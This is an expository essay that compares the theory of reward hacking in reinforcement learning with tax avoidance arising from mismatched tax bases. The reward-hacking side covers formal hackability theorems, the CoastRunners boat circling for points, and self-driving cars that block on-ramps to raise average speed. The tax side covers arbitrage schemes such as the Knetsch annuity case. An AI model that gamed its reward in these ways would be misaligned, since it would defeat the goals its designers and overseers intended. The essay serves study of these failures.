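# Structural sources of reward hackability compared with tax base mismatches

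## Proxy rewards, tax bases and what is being compared

Reward hacking happens when an AI system trained to maximise a score earns it through behaviour its designers did not want. Tax avoidance is lowering a tax bill by legal means, often by changing the form of a transaction but not its economic substance. The comparison excludes tax evasion, which is illegal. In both reward hacking and tax avoidance, a designer bases a rule on something measurable that is not quite what the designer cares about, and the agent or taxpayer responds to the rule as written. Computer scientists and tax economists have both produced formal results on when such a rule can be exploited, though how closely those results match depends on the definitions used.

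### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step, the learning system, called the agent, starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Over many attempts, training gradually adjusts the policy toward earning more reward.

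"More" here means a larger return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. There is a second way to do the same sum. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon, and they work with visit counts: how often, with later steps discounted, a policy takes each action in each state. An agent that repeats one action in one state for ever has a visit count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, for that action in that state, and zero everywhere else. The expected return J of a policy is then

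J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, F(s, a) is the visit count, and the sum runs over all states and actions. So return is a weighted sum of visit counts, with the rewards as weights. The theorem on unhackable rewards rests on that fact.

The formula does not guarantee that R is the right reward. The true reward measures what the designer wants from the agent's behaviour, while the proxy reward is the measure that training uses.

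The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the goal of the video game CoastRunners to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

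Circling earns a higher score than racing, but the researchers wanted racing. A reversal is a pair of options that the incentive and the designer's goal rank in opposite orders, and a proxy and a true reward are hackable if the allowed policies include at least one reversal. In the notation of Skalse and colleagues, there must be two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. Both inequalities are strict, so two policies that tie under one reward and differ under the other are not a reversal. This causes some trouble when the definition is applied to taxes.

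*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from researchers, retells the ten-year-old story of the boat and adds cases in which recent large models fail in the same way. It also remarks that the agent would probably never have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. The exploit therefore depended on the course as well as the score.

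According to OpenAI, designers use proxies that are easy to measure because capturing exactly what they want is often difficult or infeasible. Tax legislators face much the same problem.

### Income tax

A tax base is the legally defined quantity to which a tax rate applies. Suppose someone earns 50,000, the law allows a deduction of 5,000 for interest paid, and the rate is 20 percent. The base is 45,000 and the tax is 9,000. A deduction is worth more to people with higher rates. The same 5,000 deduction saves 1,000 of tax at 20 percent and 2,000 at 40 percent.

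Most income taxes also follow a rule called realization, under which a gain enters the base only when the owner sells. Shares bought for 100 and now worth 150 have made their owner 50 richer, but no tax is due until the sale. The rule has a constitutional history in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920) that income from a capital investment was not truly income until realized. Shaviro (2025), who recounts the case in *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig-Simon Income Definition*, considers the opinion incoherent.

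Economists defined income differently. In 1938, Henry Simons of the University of Chicago, building on work by Robert Haig, defined it as consumption plus the change in wealth over the period, both at market value. This is called the comprehensive income base, or Haig-Simons income. Someone who spends 40,000 in a year and ends it 15,000 wealthier has an income of 55,000, whether the 15,000 came from unspent wages or from a rise in the price of shares that were not sold. According to Shaviro, tax experts in the mid-1980s widely saw moving the legal base toward this definition as the chief aim of tax policy; today it is one tool among several. One of its attractions, directly relevant to exploitation, is that taxing equal market values equally should reduce the wasteful tax planning that unequal taxation should encourage, a claim Shaviro calls plausible but not proven.

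No country's tax base is fully comprehensive, partly because some of it is hard to measure. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), based in London, notes in its Mirrlees Review of the tax system that the incomes of the self-employed and some capital gains are hard to assess. Other gaps are harder to justify. These include base mismatches, where the law taxes economically similar things differently or counts the two sides of one transaction by different rules. The IFS gives the example of people who own and run a small firm and can pay themselves in salary or in dividends. The two are close substitutes but are taxed differently, so the owner picks the one with the lower tax. *Tax Shelters*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, attributes many of the unintentional gaps that shelters exploit to mismatches of this sort, which are often subtle and found in complex rules.

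### Three principles of tax avoidance

Particular tax avoidance schemes come and go as the law changes. In *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance*, Stiglitz (1986) argued that most common schemes use one or more of three underlying principles.

- **Postponement**, or deferral: a tax paid later costs less than the same tax paid now. At 5 percent interest, about 61 set aside today will cover a tax of 100 due in ten years.
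- **Arbitrage across rates**: income moves to a person, or to a year, with a lower rate. If a parent who pays 40 percent shifts 1,000 of investment income to a child who pays 15 percent, the family's tax falls from 400 to 150.
- **Arbitrage across kinds of income**, or conversion: a return takes on a form that the law treats better. For someone in a 50 percent bracket, 1,000 of interest bears 500 of tax, while 1,000 of long-term capital gain, taxed at two-fifths of the full rate, bears 200.

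The middle case is cross-party arbitrage when income moves between people who then share the tax saving. Stiglitz traces each principle to a different feature of the tax. Postponement arises from a cash basis, which counts income when money changes hands. Arbitrage between people requires marginal rates (the rate on the last unit earned) that rise with income. Conversion arises from attempts to use the tax system to encourage particular activities, such as risky ventures or saving for retirement.

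In a simplified version of one of Stiglitz's schemes, an investor in the 50 percent bracket borrows 1,000 at 10 percent and buys gold, which also rises by 10 percent. After a year the investor sells the gold, gains 100, and pays 100 of interest, so the profit before tax is zero. But the interest is deductible at 50 percent, which saves 50, and the gain is taxed at only 20 percent, which costs 20. This leaves the investor 30 ahead after tax. Tax arbitrage is the use of offsetting transactions like these to lower tax without changing the taxpayer's economic position.

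### The two claims

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it is trivial, meaning that it scores every policy the same, or equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order. There can be exceptions when only a finite number of policies is available.

The claim about taxes is that any base short of a comprehensive one leaves room for arbitrage. It has no single canonical proof, but the closest published statement is in *Tax Shelters, Dutch Books, and the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (Chorvat 2007). The paper argues that a tax law built on distinctions without an economic basis, and applied consistently, will always allow arbitrage, even if judges read the rules by their purpose instead of their letter. Applying this argument to every base short of a comprehensive one requires a further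 premise, that any base which omits part of comprehensive income must distinguish between things of equal market value.

The tax claim is too strong as it stands. *The Johansson-Samuelson Theorem in General Equilibrium* (Menoncin and Panteghini, 2008) restates the classic result that a comprehensive income tax at a uniform rate leaves investment decisions unchanged under certain conditions. But a cash-flow tax does too, and its base is much narrower.

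Both claims concern what is possible, not what will happen. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Stiglitz shows that an astute taxpayer in a perfect capital market could escape all tax on capital income, but notes that many people evidently pay it.

### The mapping

To compare the claims, one has to decide what in a tax system corresponds to the true reward and what to the proxy. The tempting answer, that the tax base is the proxy, does not work. An agent tries to make its proxy reward large, and a taxpayer tries to make the tax base small. What the taxpayer tries to make large is the amount left over after tax. That gives the following correspondence:

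| Training an agent | Income tax |
|---|---|
| Policy | A plan: what to earn, borrow, buy and sell, and when |
| True reward | The plan's value before tax |
| Proxy reward | What the taxpayer keeps after tax |
| Reversal | A plan worth less than another before tax and more after it |
| Hackable | At least one such pair among the plans open to the taxpayer |

Neither Skalse and colleagues nor Stiglitz makes this pairing. It is an inference from their definitions, and so is whatever follows from it.

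Let V be the value of a plan before tax, T the tax, and K what the taxpayer keeps, so that K = V − T. If the tax is a fixed share t of true value, then K = (1 − t)V, and at any rate below 100 percent the taxpayer ranks all plans as they would without the tax. In reward terms, K is equivalent to V. Now suppose the tax base omits some of the value. Plan A yields 100, all of it taxable at 40 percent, so the taxpayer keeps 60. Plan B yields 90, but the law exempts half, so the tax is 18 and the taxpayer keeps 72. The exemption reverses the ranking, so the taxpayer prefers B even though A is worth more before tax.

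Tax economists already have a test very close to this one. Ruf (2012), in *Broadening the Tax Base of Neutral Business Taxes*, starts from the usual definition, under which a business tax is neutral if it doesn't change whether any investment is worth making. Ruf points out that this is too weak when an investor must choose between two profitable projects. The stronger requirement is that the project with the higher value before tax also has the higher value after it. A tax that meets this requirement has no reversals. Most tax codes cap the total write-off for an asset at its cost, and a tax with this cap can pass the weak test but fail the strong one.

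The gold scheme is worth zero before tax, the same as doing nothing, and 30 after tax. The tax breaks a tie, which does not count as a reversal under the strict definition. But with a non-deductible broker's fee of 5, the scheme loses 5 before tax and makes 25 after tax, which is a reversal. Real transactions nearly always cost something, so pure arbitrage does produce reversals in practice.

### The rival choice of goal

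Legislatures pass tax laws to raise revenue, to serve some idea of fairness, and sometimes to change behavior, not to preserve everyone's ranking of investments. The true reward could therefore instead be defined as whatever the legislature intended. Stiglitz expressly sets aside the reasons behind the provisions that create avoidance opportunities, which suits using the pre-tax ranking as the true reward. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics refers to unintentional gaps, a description that already relies on legislative intent.

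The choice of standard can change how a tax is judged. A pollution tax may, by design, make the more profitable of two factories the less profitable one. That is a reversal when measured against private value before tax, but it is also the tax's intended effect. The IFS has a presumption in favour of neutrality, but it accepts such departures for environmental harms and sees a likely case for one in corporate research. Even a textbook avoidance move can serve the law's purpose. Stiglitz notes that people who shift income from high-rate to low-rate years bring their tax closer to one on lifetime income, which seems a fairer base than annual income.

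Costless arbitrage looks worse when measured by lost revenue than by lost pre-tax value. O'Reilly argues in *Economics and Economic Substance* that a deal can be profitable only after tax without resources having gone to the wrong place. Without its fee, the gold scheme wastes no pre-tax value, but it can still lose revenue. If the lender is, say, a tax-exempt pension fund, the investor's gain of 30 comes from the Treasury. If the lender instead pays 50 percent tax on the interest it receives, the Treasury collects another 50 and ends up 20 ahead, so the revenue measure has to count everyone in the deal.

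When the tax is a fixed share of true value, pre-tax value and revenue do not conflict as goals, because the plan that leaves the taxpayer with the most also yields the most tax. Otherwise, the two goals diverge. Pre-tax value is the better working choice because it fits both Ruf's test and the formal definition of hackability, but a judgment about a subsidy or a costless shelter means little unless the goal behind it is stated.

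## The cleaning robot and the theorem on unhackable rewards

A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues show this with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. A reward is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the robot earns the number for each room it cleans. Under the reward [1, 2, 3], cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 4.

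Suppose the owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the proxy omits the kitchen and is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy never reverses the owner's preferences. It scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner is indifferent between them, and breaking a tie does not count as a reversal. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, leaving [1, 0, 0], it does reverse a preference. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

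A proxy can also leave out differences in importance. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1], which counts rooms, is safe because one room is worth at most 2 to the owner and two rooms are worth at least 2.5, so a higher count is always better. But if the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more alone than the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5, while the proxy still scores the pair higher, 2 to 1.

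Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that a reward can safely omit things if together they matter less than any one thing it includes. They found no simple rule that covers every case, so the designer has to check that the proxy reward and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

### Simplified rewards

A pair of rewards is unhackable for an uninteresting reason when the two are equivalent or one is trivial. Neither reason applies to the robot's two safe proxies.

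One of them is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification, a proxy that only merges distinctions. It must keep every tie under the true reward, reverse no strict preference, and turn at least one strict preference into a tie. Counting rooms simplifies [1, 1.5, 2] because it treats the three single rooms as equal and reverses no preference. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1] but does not simplify it, because it breaks the owner's tie between the attic and the kitchen.

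Giving two policies equal value can force other pairs of policies to have equal value too. If cleaning all three rooms is worth the same as cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen, the attic's reward must be zero, so cleaning the attic adds nothing in any combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this change flattens into a square.

### Why returns are linear

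The robot's score is a sum over rooms. The return of an agent that acts over many steps can also be written as a sum, by grouping its discounted rewards by state and action instead of by time. Each state-action pair then contributes its reward multiplied by its discounted visit count. So if one policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two others, its return is also halfway between theirs, for any reward function.

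The smallest example in Skalse and colleagues has two states, 0 and 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability and chooses its next state at each step. The discount factor is 0.5, and there are four deterministic policies. The table shows the visit counts that follow from this description for each policy, and the returns under a reward of 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving back and 1 for staying in state 1.

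| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 and remain | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to 1 and remain | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In every column, the entries for the two "go" policies add up to one and a half times the entry for staying put plus half the entry for switching. Because returns are linear, the same equation holds for the returns under any reward. Here, 1 + 3 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5. This equation limits how a reward can order the four policies. Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders correspond to a reward, and that if three of the policies tie, the fourth ties with them.

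*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the visit counts of all policies, including those that randomize, fill the convex shape spanned by the visit counts of the non-random policies. In the two-state example, this shape is a flat, four-sided figure.

### The proof for open sets of policies

Even the robot's safe proxy becomes unsafe if the robot can randomize. Skalse and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their numbers. Take the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1] again. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. When the robot always cleans its chosen room, the attic and the kitchen tie under the true reward, and the attic scores higher under the proxy.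 If it cleans the attic slightly less often, the attic still scores higher under the proxy but now scores lower under the true reward.

Theorem 1 in Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy close enough to it. On any such set, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The argument, slightly rearranged, goes like this:

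1. Start from the visit counts of a policy inside the open set. A small enough step in any direction leads to the visit counts of another allowed policy.
2. Under a non-trivial reward, some steps raise the return, the opposite steps lower it, and others leave it unchanged. The steps that leave it unchanged form a flat contour through the starting point. This is a line if visit counts vary in two dimensions and a plane if they vary in three.
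3. If the contours of the proxy and the true reward differ, they cross at the starting point and cut its surroundings into four wedges. In one wedge the proxy return is higher than at the start and the true return is lower. Any policy there forms a reversal with the starting policy, so an unhackable pair must share a contour.
4. With a shared contour, the two returns rise either on the same side of it or on opposite sides. Opposite sides would again give a reversal, so they rise on the same side.
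5. Linearity means that contours run in the same direction everywhere. The two rewards therefore agree about every pair of policies, including pairs far from the starting point.

"Close" in the definition refers to action probabilities, but the steps above are in visit counts. Skalse and colleagues show that the two kinds of closeness match for policies that take every action with positive probability. Such a policy reaches every state, so we can recover its action probabilities from its visit counts by division.

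The proof is shorter if the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies and then stick with the result. If the true reward and the proxy are non-trivial and unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst one. Under the true reward, any other policy has the same value as a gamble that picks the best policy with some probability α and the worst otherwise. Under the proxy, it has the same value as a gamble with probability β. If α and β differed, a gamble with a probability halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, making the rewards hackable. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two rankings agree. Theorem 1 is harder to prove because it covers agents that cannot remember a coin toss.

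The theorem applies to the set of all policies because that set contains an open set. It still applies if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that training will never produce most policies and only the good ones matter. The set of policies within a small margin of the best return also contains an open set, because a slight change to an optimal policy reduces its return only slightly. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies, meaning those that in every state take one action with at least, say, 95 percent probability.

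Two policies can both be close to perfect and still form a reversal. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1], a robot that cleans everything earns 2 on the proxy and 3 on the true reward. A robot that skips the kitchen one time in ten earns 2 and 2.9, while one that instead skips the attic one time in twenty earns 1.95 and 2.95. The robot that sometimes skips the kitchen therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

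Skalse and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for one narrow task does not by itself make it safe if the reward leaves out everything else people value. If the true reward covers all of those values, the narrow reward is a non-equivalent proxy for it, and the pair is hackable over the set of all policies. Safety then has to come from limiting the available policies, limiting the optimization, or not relying on reward maximization at all.

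### Finite sets and the 2026 correction

The result changes when the set of policies is finite, because policies can't then vary in small steps. One example is the set of all non-random policies in a finite environment. According to Theorem 2, every reward on such a set has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

The proof changes the true reward gradually until every number in it has the opposite sign, which reverses every strict preference between policies. Returns change continuously, so a preference must become a tie before it can reverse. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first moment at which a strict preference becomes a tie. The reward at that moment has a tie where the original had a preference, and it has reversed nothing, so it is the unhackable partner needed to prove the theorem. The path must avoid trivial rewards, or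 all the policies might tie at once.

The original theorem required only that two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is not enough. With two policies, a reward can only rank either one higher or tie them, so a second reward must either be equivalent to the first, be hackable or be trivial. The same holds for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a single line, because moving along the line always raises the return, always lowers it or never changes it. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

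The correction can be understood geometrically. When all visit counts lie on a line, the trivial rewards form a wall between the original reward and its opposite, so every path from one to the other has to cross it. When three policies have visit counts that are not on a line, the trivial rewards are more like a pole, and a path can go around it. The rest of the original proof still holds.

Simplifications are harder to find because they must also preserve every existing tie. By Theorem 3, a non-trivial simplification exists when visit counts differ in at least two fewer independent directions between tied policies than across the whole set of policies. One spare direction only allows rescaling the reward, which changes no rankings, so a second is needed to create a new tie.

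In the two-state example, the whole set has two directions, so a strict order can gain one tie but not two. The reward in the table already ties its bottom two policies, so it has no further non-trivial simplification. The printed formula wrongly predicts another one because it counts the three independent visit-count vectors instead of the two directions between them. The same mistake causes the error in Theorem 2.

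### The same contrast in a portfolio

The argument for Theorem 1 requires only that scores are linear and that choices can be freely adjusted by small amounts, so it also applies to a taxpayer who can divide a fixed sum among several assets in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues do not discuss taxes.

Suppose three assets return 4, 6 and 10 percent, and the law taxes only the income from the third, at 20 percent. After tax they return 4, 6 and 8 percent. The order is unchanged, so the tax passes Ruf's ranking test if the investor must choose a single asset. But an investor with 100 can also put 60 in the first asset and 40 in the third. Putting everything in the second asset earns 6 both before and after tax, while this mixture earns more than that before tax (6.4) but less after it (5.6). As with the robot, a rule that is safe for a short list of options can become hackable once the options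 can be mixed.

By the same reasoning, a tax creates no reversals among such portfolios if after-tax returns rise in a straight line with pre-tax returns. A uniform tax on the whole return meets this condition, and so does a 50 percent tax on the part of the return above 4 percent, which leaves after-tax returns of 4, 5 and 7 percent. The second tax exempts the first 4 percent of every return, so an unhackable tax need not have a comprehensive base, at least when the amount invested is fixed.

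### Flawed world models

An agent can have the right reward and still be wrong about what its actions will do. Many agents plan with a world model, which predicts the next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the definition of hackability to this case. Two world models are exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair of world models is exploitable unless one is trivial or the two are equivalent. As with rewards, this remains true when the set includes only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies.

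The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because returns are not linear in a world model's probabilities. A wrong prediction about one step affects where the agent is at every later step. The new proof uses how returns respond to small shifts in the policy. If some shift raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the shift form a reversal. If no such shift exists anywhere in the open set, the two returns always rise together there. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies. Theorem 1 on rewards follows as a special case.

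The step about small shifts requires only that both scores vary smoothly, so it also works for taxes whose rates rise with income, at least away from bracket thresholds. The paper does not make this claim, which is an inference from its proof.

The parallel fails for finite sets of policies. The paper gives an example with two states and a reward of 1 for the correct action in each. One policy always acts correctly, one never does, and one takes the same action everywhere, which is correct in only one of the states. The agent is equally likely to start in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy earns 10 and the second earns 0 under any world model. The third earns between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on how often the model predicts each state. Every world model therefore ranks the three policies the same way, so no pair of models is unexploitable without being equivalent.

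The guarantee of an interesting safe alternative fails here, but this failure is harmless because even a badly wrong model could not mislead the agent about these three policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which finite sets allow a safe, non-equivalent model.

### Small reversals and unlikely ones

A single reversal makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if the difference is a billionth of a point or no training run would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward the same as the opposite. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward undervalues doing so. Simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward are more worrying, because an agent may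 pass through them early in training and give its designers false confidence before the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimizing a proxy backfires. They randomly generated small environments, including grids, trees and cliffs, drew pairs of rewards, and blended each pair to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy increasingly hard. By Theorem 1, nearly all of these pairs were hackable, yet the true return rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure counts only that pattern of failure, and randomly drawn rewards differ from those people design, but it does show that far more pairs were hackable than were hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite a higher rate for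 hand-built proxies, which led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

One remedy is to apply the definition only to the policies that a training run passes through. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this for models that learn from a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects answers. The proxy is the share of answers accepted, and the true reward is the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 60 percent while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 20 percent. Correct answers still rise, from 45 to 48 percent of the total, so there is no reversal. If the wrong share had reached 30 percent, correct answers would have fallen to 42 percent. A reversal occurs if, at any point in the run, correct answers fall because the growing wrong share outweighs the higher acceptance, even if correctness later recovers.

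*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as particularly strict, and it narrows the set of policies further. Its guarantee for a repaired reward covers only two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy. This test is much easier to pass, but it leaves every other policy unchecked.

The strict definition also misses some failures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can raise the proxy while leaving the quality of the work unchanged. The definition would miss a costless tax shelter for the same reason. A proxy can also do damage without ranking a bad answer above the best one. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the proxy scores a bad answer above the model's current average but below the best answer. If the model starts out more likely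 to give the bad answer than the best one, training can stall at the bad answer.

Other researchers measure how much two rewards differ instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Karwowski and colleagues use the angle between the directions in which the two returns rise most steeply in visit-count space. An angle of zero means the rewards are equivalent. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, a policy change that gains at least half as much proxy return as the best conceivable change of the same size cannot lower the true return. The distances in *STARC* (2023) are likewise zero only for equivalent rewards, and they bound the worst possible loss from above and below.

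For world models, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal only if both models disagree by more than a margin ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, the size of possible reversals grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon. The paper's simple bound is about 100δ at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000δ at 0.99. An agent that plans ten times further ahead therefore needs a model about a hundred times more accurate for the same assurance.

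In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) depart further from the original definition, which they call "clearly too restrictive". They object that a proxy can be unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward. The objection is fair for open sets of policies, but they overlook the finite case. Their own definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. It is hackable if a policy that maximizes it can earn less true reward than the base policy.

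In one of the paper's tests, a few self-driving cars help manage traffic. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in normal driving. But the cars that maximized average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,400. In the four other test environments, the true reward also fell below the base policy's. The paper uses the same definition to justify keeping a trained policy close to the base policy.

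This definition classifies the cleaning robot's proxies more sensibly. Suppose the base policy cleans each room with probability 1/2, so that it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Maximizing [1, 1, 0] leaves at least two rooms clean, so that proxy is safe even for a robot that can randomize. Maximizing [1, 0, 0] may leave only one room clean, so that proxy is still hackable. The portfolio tax is also safe under this definition. It reverses the ranking of some pairs of portfolios, but putting everything in the 10 percent asset is the best plan both before and after tax.

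However, the result depends on the choice of base policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that doing worse than a very good base policy may not be harmful, and that a single reference point cannot separate a slight shortfall from a disaster. They similarly object to the original definition because knowing that two rewards are hackable is not enough to determine whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

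Their alternative uses two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world arranged at random. In their grid example these are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has destroyed half of what people would have had without it.

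## Knetsch's annuity and the tax base that leaves nothing to exploit

In December 1953 Karl Knetsch, aged 60, bought ten annuity bonds for $4,004,000. The bonds would pay him an income from the age of 90. He put up $4,000 and borrowed the rest from the seller, the Sam Houston Life Insurance Company. The bonds grew by 2.5 percent a year and the loan cost 3.5 percent, so the deal was sure to lose money before tax.

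In the scheme before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), the profit depended on a tax deduction. Each December Knetsch paid his interest in advance, and a few days later he borrowed back nearly all the value his annuity bonds would gain over the coming year. Over 1953 and 1954 he paid the company $294,570 and received $203,000 in these loans, which left him $91,570 out of pocket. But he also deducted $290,570 of interest, which would have cut his tax by about $233,298 and left him $141,728 ahead. The contract promised an annuity of $90,171 a month, but if he had kept borrowing against the growth until he was 90, the remaining value would have provided $43 a month.

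Doing nothing costs nothing before or after tax. For those two years, Knetsch's plan was worth $91,570 less than doing nothing before tax and $141,728 more after it. The ranking of the two options therefore reverses in the exact sense, with both inequalities strict.

For every $100 he borrowed, Knetsch paid $3.50 a year in interest and earned $2.50 in growth, so he lost $1 before tax. Deducting $3.50 saves more than $1 at any tax rate above about 29 percent, and Knetsch's deductions saved him about 80 cents on the dollar. If the law had taxed the growth in the same year and at the same rate, the tax would have reduced his loss but never turned it into a gain. Weisbach (1999), in *Implications of Implicit Taxes*, attributes the problem to this difference in timing, since the interest was deducted immediately and the growth was taxed later.

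The tax on the gain did come later. Knetsch ended the deal in 1956, by which time he had paid $441,315 in interest on bonds that had gained $304,000. He told the Court that he had lost money overall, even with the deductions, because he owed tax on the gain. The Court set this argument aside, but the arithmetic supports it. If the gain was taxed at the same 80 percent, he ended up about $27,000 behind, ignoring interest on the delayed tax. He needed a longer delay or a lower tax rate at the end to come out ahead over the life of the contract.

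Six justices refused the deduction. They found "nothing of substance to be realized" apart from the deduction itself, and called the $91,570 the company's fee for providing a facade of loans. Justice Douglas, one of three dissenters, pointed out that anyone who borrows at 5 or 6 percent to buy securities with a very low yield may also want only the deduction, and he thought Congress should deal with the problem. Congress had already done so for annuities bought after March 1, 1954. Its committee reports described the same scheme, in which the tax saving reduces the real cost of the interest to less than the annuity's growth.

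Both responses were narrow fixes, since the Court struck down one deal and Congress closed off one product. A more ambitious question is whether any tax base would have left Knetsch with nothing to exploit.

### Samuelson's machine

Samuelson (1964) gave the best-known answer in *Tax Deductibility of Economic Depreciation to Insure Invariant Valuations*. If an income tax lets owners deduct the true fall in an asset's value, the asset is worth the same to everyone, whatever their tax rate.

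Suppose a machine will pay 110 in a year and then be worthless. If the interest rate is 10 percent and there is no tax, the machine is worth 100 today, because 100 lent at 10 percent also becomes 110. Under a 40 percent income tax, the owner deducts the machine's 100 loss in value from the 110, pays tax of 4 on the remaining 10, and keeps 106. The tax also applies to interest, so lending earns 6 percent after tax. The machine is still worth 100, because 100 lent at that rate also becomes 106.

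The same result holds at every tax rate below 100 percent. If the machine is worth W and the tax rate is t, the owner keeps 110 − t(110 − W). This must equal what the owner would have after tax from lending out W, which is W × (1 + 0.1(1 − t)). Collecting terms gives 110(1 − t) = 1.1W(1 − t). The factor 1 − t cancels, so W is 100.

For assets that last longer, Benge and Fane (2006), in *Adjustment costs and the neutrality of income taxes*, give a short proof that works one year at a time. Let W be the asset's value now, W′ its value a year later, C the cash it pays in between and r the interest rate. After tax, holding the asset must earn as much as lending its value:

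r(1 − t)W = C + (W′ − W) − t(C − D)

Here D is the deduction for depreciation. If D is the true fall in value, W − W′, the right-hand side becomes (1 − t)(C + W′ − W). Dividing both sides by 1 − t gives the equation that would hold without tax. Repeating the step for each year gives the asset's value today as the discounted sum of its pre-tax payments. This holds even if the tax rate changes from year to year.

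The deduction must match the true fall in value each year. Suppose a machine pays 110 after one year and 121 after two. It is worth 200 at the start and 110 after the first payment, so its value falls by 90 in the first year and 110 in the second. If the law instead allows a deduction of 100 each year, the total is the same but 10 of it comes a year early. At a 40 percent tax rate, the machine is now worth about 200.21. Someone who paid 200.10 for it would lose a little money before tax and make a little after tax.

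Sims (2012), in *Economic Depreciation, Accrual Taxation, and the Samuelson Theorem*, shows that taxing cash flow less true depreciation is exactly equivalent to taxing value as it accrues. Samuelson's base is therefore the comprehensive base applied to assets. If owners can deduct falls in value, they must also be taxed on rises, including Knetsch's 2.5 percent, whether or not they sell. How a government could do this in practice is a separate problem. According to *Economic Depreciation and Invariant Valuation*, Fane extended the theorem in 1987 to cover risk, using securities whose payments depend on how events turn out.

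"True depreciation" has two meanings, though, and Bond and Devereux (1995) show in *A note on the taxation of capital income and economic rents* that the theorem holds for only one of them. Samuelson meant the fall in the asset's value to its owner, while later writers often meant the fall in its replacement cost. The two differ when the owner earns more than a normal return, for instance from a monopoly.

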